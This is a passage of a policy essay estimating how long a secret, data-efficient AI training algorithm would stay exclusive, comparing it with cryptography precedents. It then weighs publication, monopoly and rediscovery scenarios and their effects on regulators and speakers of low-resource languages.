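The table compares recent AI examples with older secrets from cryptography. Epoch AI gives the figure for AlphaFold 2, and Cloutier and colleagues give those for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

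| Method or model | Who had it first | How others caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encryption method now called RSA | British intelligence, 1973 | Three researchers at MIT rediscovered it | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Two Israeli researchers published it | About 16 years |
| RC4, a commercial cipher | RSA Data Security, 1987 | Someone posted the code online | 7 years |
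| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, 2020 | Academics came close to reproducing it | 7 months |
| o1 | OpenAI, 2024 | DeepSeek matched its test scores | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, 2025 | Moonshot surpassed its test scores | 4.8 months |

The AI developers showed everyone what their systems could do, while British intelligence and IBM kept even the existence of their methods secret. Rivals who know that something is possible have good reason to pay for research into how to do it. RC4 was a commercial product, and its algorithm still stayed secret for seven years, but other companies could use different ciphers, so they had less reason to work it out.

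These AI figures understate how long a company has a method to itself, because they start when the company reveals the result. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a gap of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. Adding four to seven months to the figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 9 to 16 months of exclusive use. A radically new learning algorithm may stay exclusive for even longer, because the table can't include methods that are still secret, and rivals can match a model's scores without using the same method.

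A sample-efficient algorithm could be hard to keep secret. Its code might fit on a memory stick, so a thief would need to copy far less data than if they were stealing a trained model or a large dataset. If it worked on a few hundred million tokens, university researchers could also test their own ideas at modest cost. An algorithm that worked only in very large training runs would be easier to protect, because few rivals could afford the experiments. An algorithm that AI systems invented inside a company's data centre, as Forethought expects, might also be easier to protect, because fewer employees might understand it well enough to recreate it elsewhere. Someone could still steal the files, though.

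A company that sold a model built with a secret method might have about a year before a rival found something equivalent. If it used the model only internally, it might keep its lead for several years.

### If the algorithm is published

The amount of computation a published algorithm needed would determine who could use it. If it cut both data and computation a thousandfold, a university department, a small company or a criminal group could train a capable model on openly licensed text for about $50,000. If it used less text but as much total computation as current methods, only wealthy companies and governments could afford a training run.

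Publishers of ordinary text could not stop new developers, or a small group that wanted one model for a harmful purpose. The new developers would still need specialised data for some professions, realistic practice tasks and enough chips to serve their users. Large firms would have the same algorithm and more of everything else, so many of the new developers would probably serve niches. The small group would not need customers or a large data centre, so the published method would remove most of its obstacles.

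### If one firm keeps it

Only the firm that held the algorithm could build models this way, and it might not be one of today's leaders. Tucker's argument that a gain in efficiency leaves firms' ranking unchanged assumes that they all have the same algorithm. A start-up with a secret method could overtake a company with far more data if it could get enough chips. If the method also cut training computation a thousandfold, the start-up would gain the equivalent of 4 to 10 years of ordinary algorithmic progress, at the recent rate of two- to sixfold a year.

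Rivals without the algorithm would still need trillions of tokens, so licences and crawling limits would restrict them but not the leader. They could still distil any model the leader sold access to. The leader's model would need private workplace data to learn many jobs, and customers might supply it willingly because the model could learn their business so quickly. Regulators would have only one company to inspect, but they would first have to find out about the algorithm.

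### If rivals rediscover it within a year

Judging by the recent AI cases, this outcome is the most likely if the first firm sells its model. The next firms to use the method would probably be those with strong researchers and enough computing power for many experiments. Their models would compete with the first firm's, but these firms would still need chips, private data and customers. If an open-weight developer followed the second firm by four to seven months, anyone could download such a model 16 to 19 months after the discovery.

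Governments would have little time to write new rules. The EU took about three years to pass its AI Act after the European Commission proposed it, so officials would probably have to rely on existing powers in the first year. They could use that year to test the first firm's models and help defenders prepare. The first firm might also use its models to speed up its research and stay ahead after other firms learned its secret.

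### Languages and countries with little text

A developer can't buy billions of tokens in a language that has only a few thousand books. Tucker and colleagues therefore expect better data efficiency to bring some of its clearest benefits in fields where data is scarce. A learner that learned language as efficiently as an adult could become fluent from the equivalent of about 1,500 books.

A developer could use recordings to train a model in a language that people seldom write. If families talked as much as those in the First 1,000 Days project, recordings from 6 to 25 homes would supply as many words as an adult has heard and read. The model might converse well but know little about medicine or law, because families seldom discuss either at home. It would have to learn those subjects from other languages.

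Developers already use stronger models to fill some of these gaps. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller models. This method needs no new learning algorithm, but the smaller models may learn the larger model's mistakes. Few people may be available to correct those mistakes in a rare language.

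If the algorithm were public and cheap to run, a small country could train a model on its own archives without a foreign developer. It would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff to run the model for its population. If one foreign firm kept the algorithm to itself, the country might have to hand over its archives to get a good model in its own language. Speakers of a rare language can now bargain as a group, because they hold most of the recordings a developer would need. With a more efficient learner, the developer could get enough recordings from a few families.
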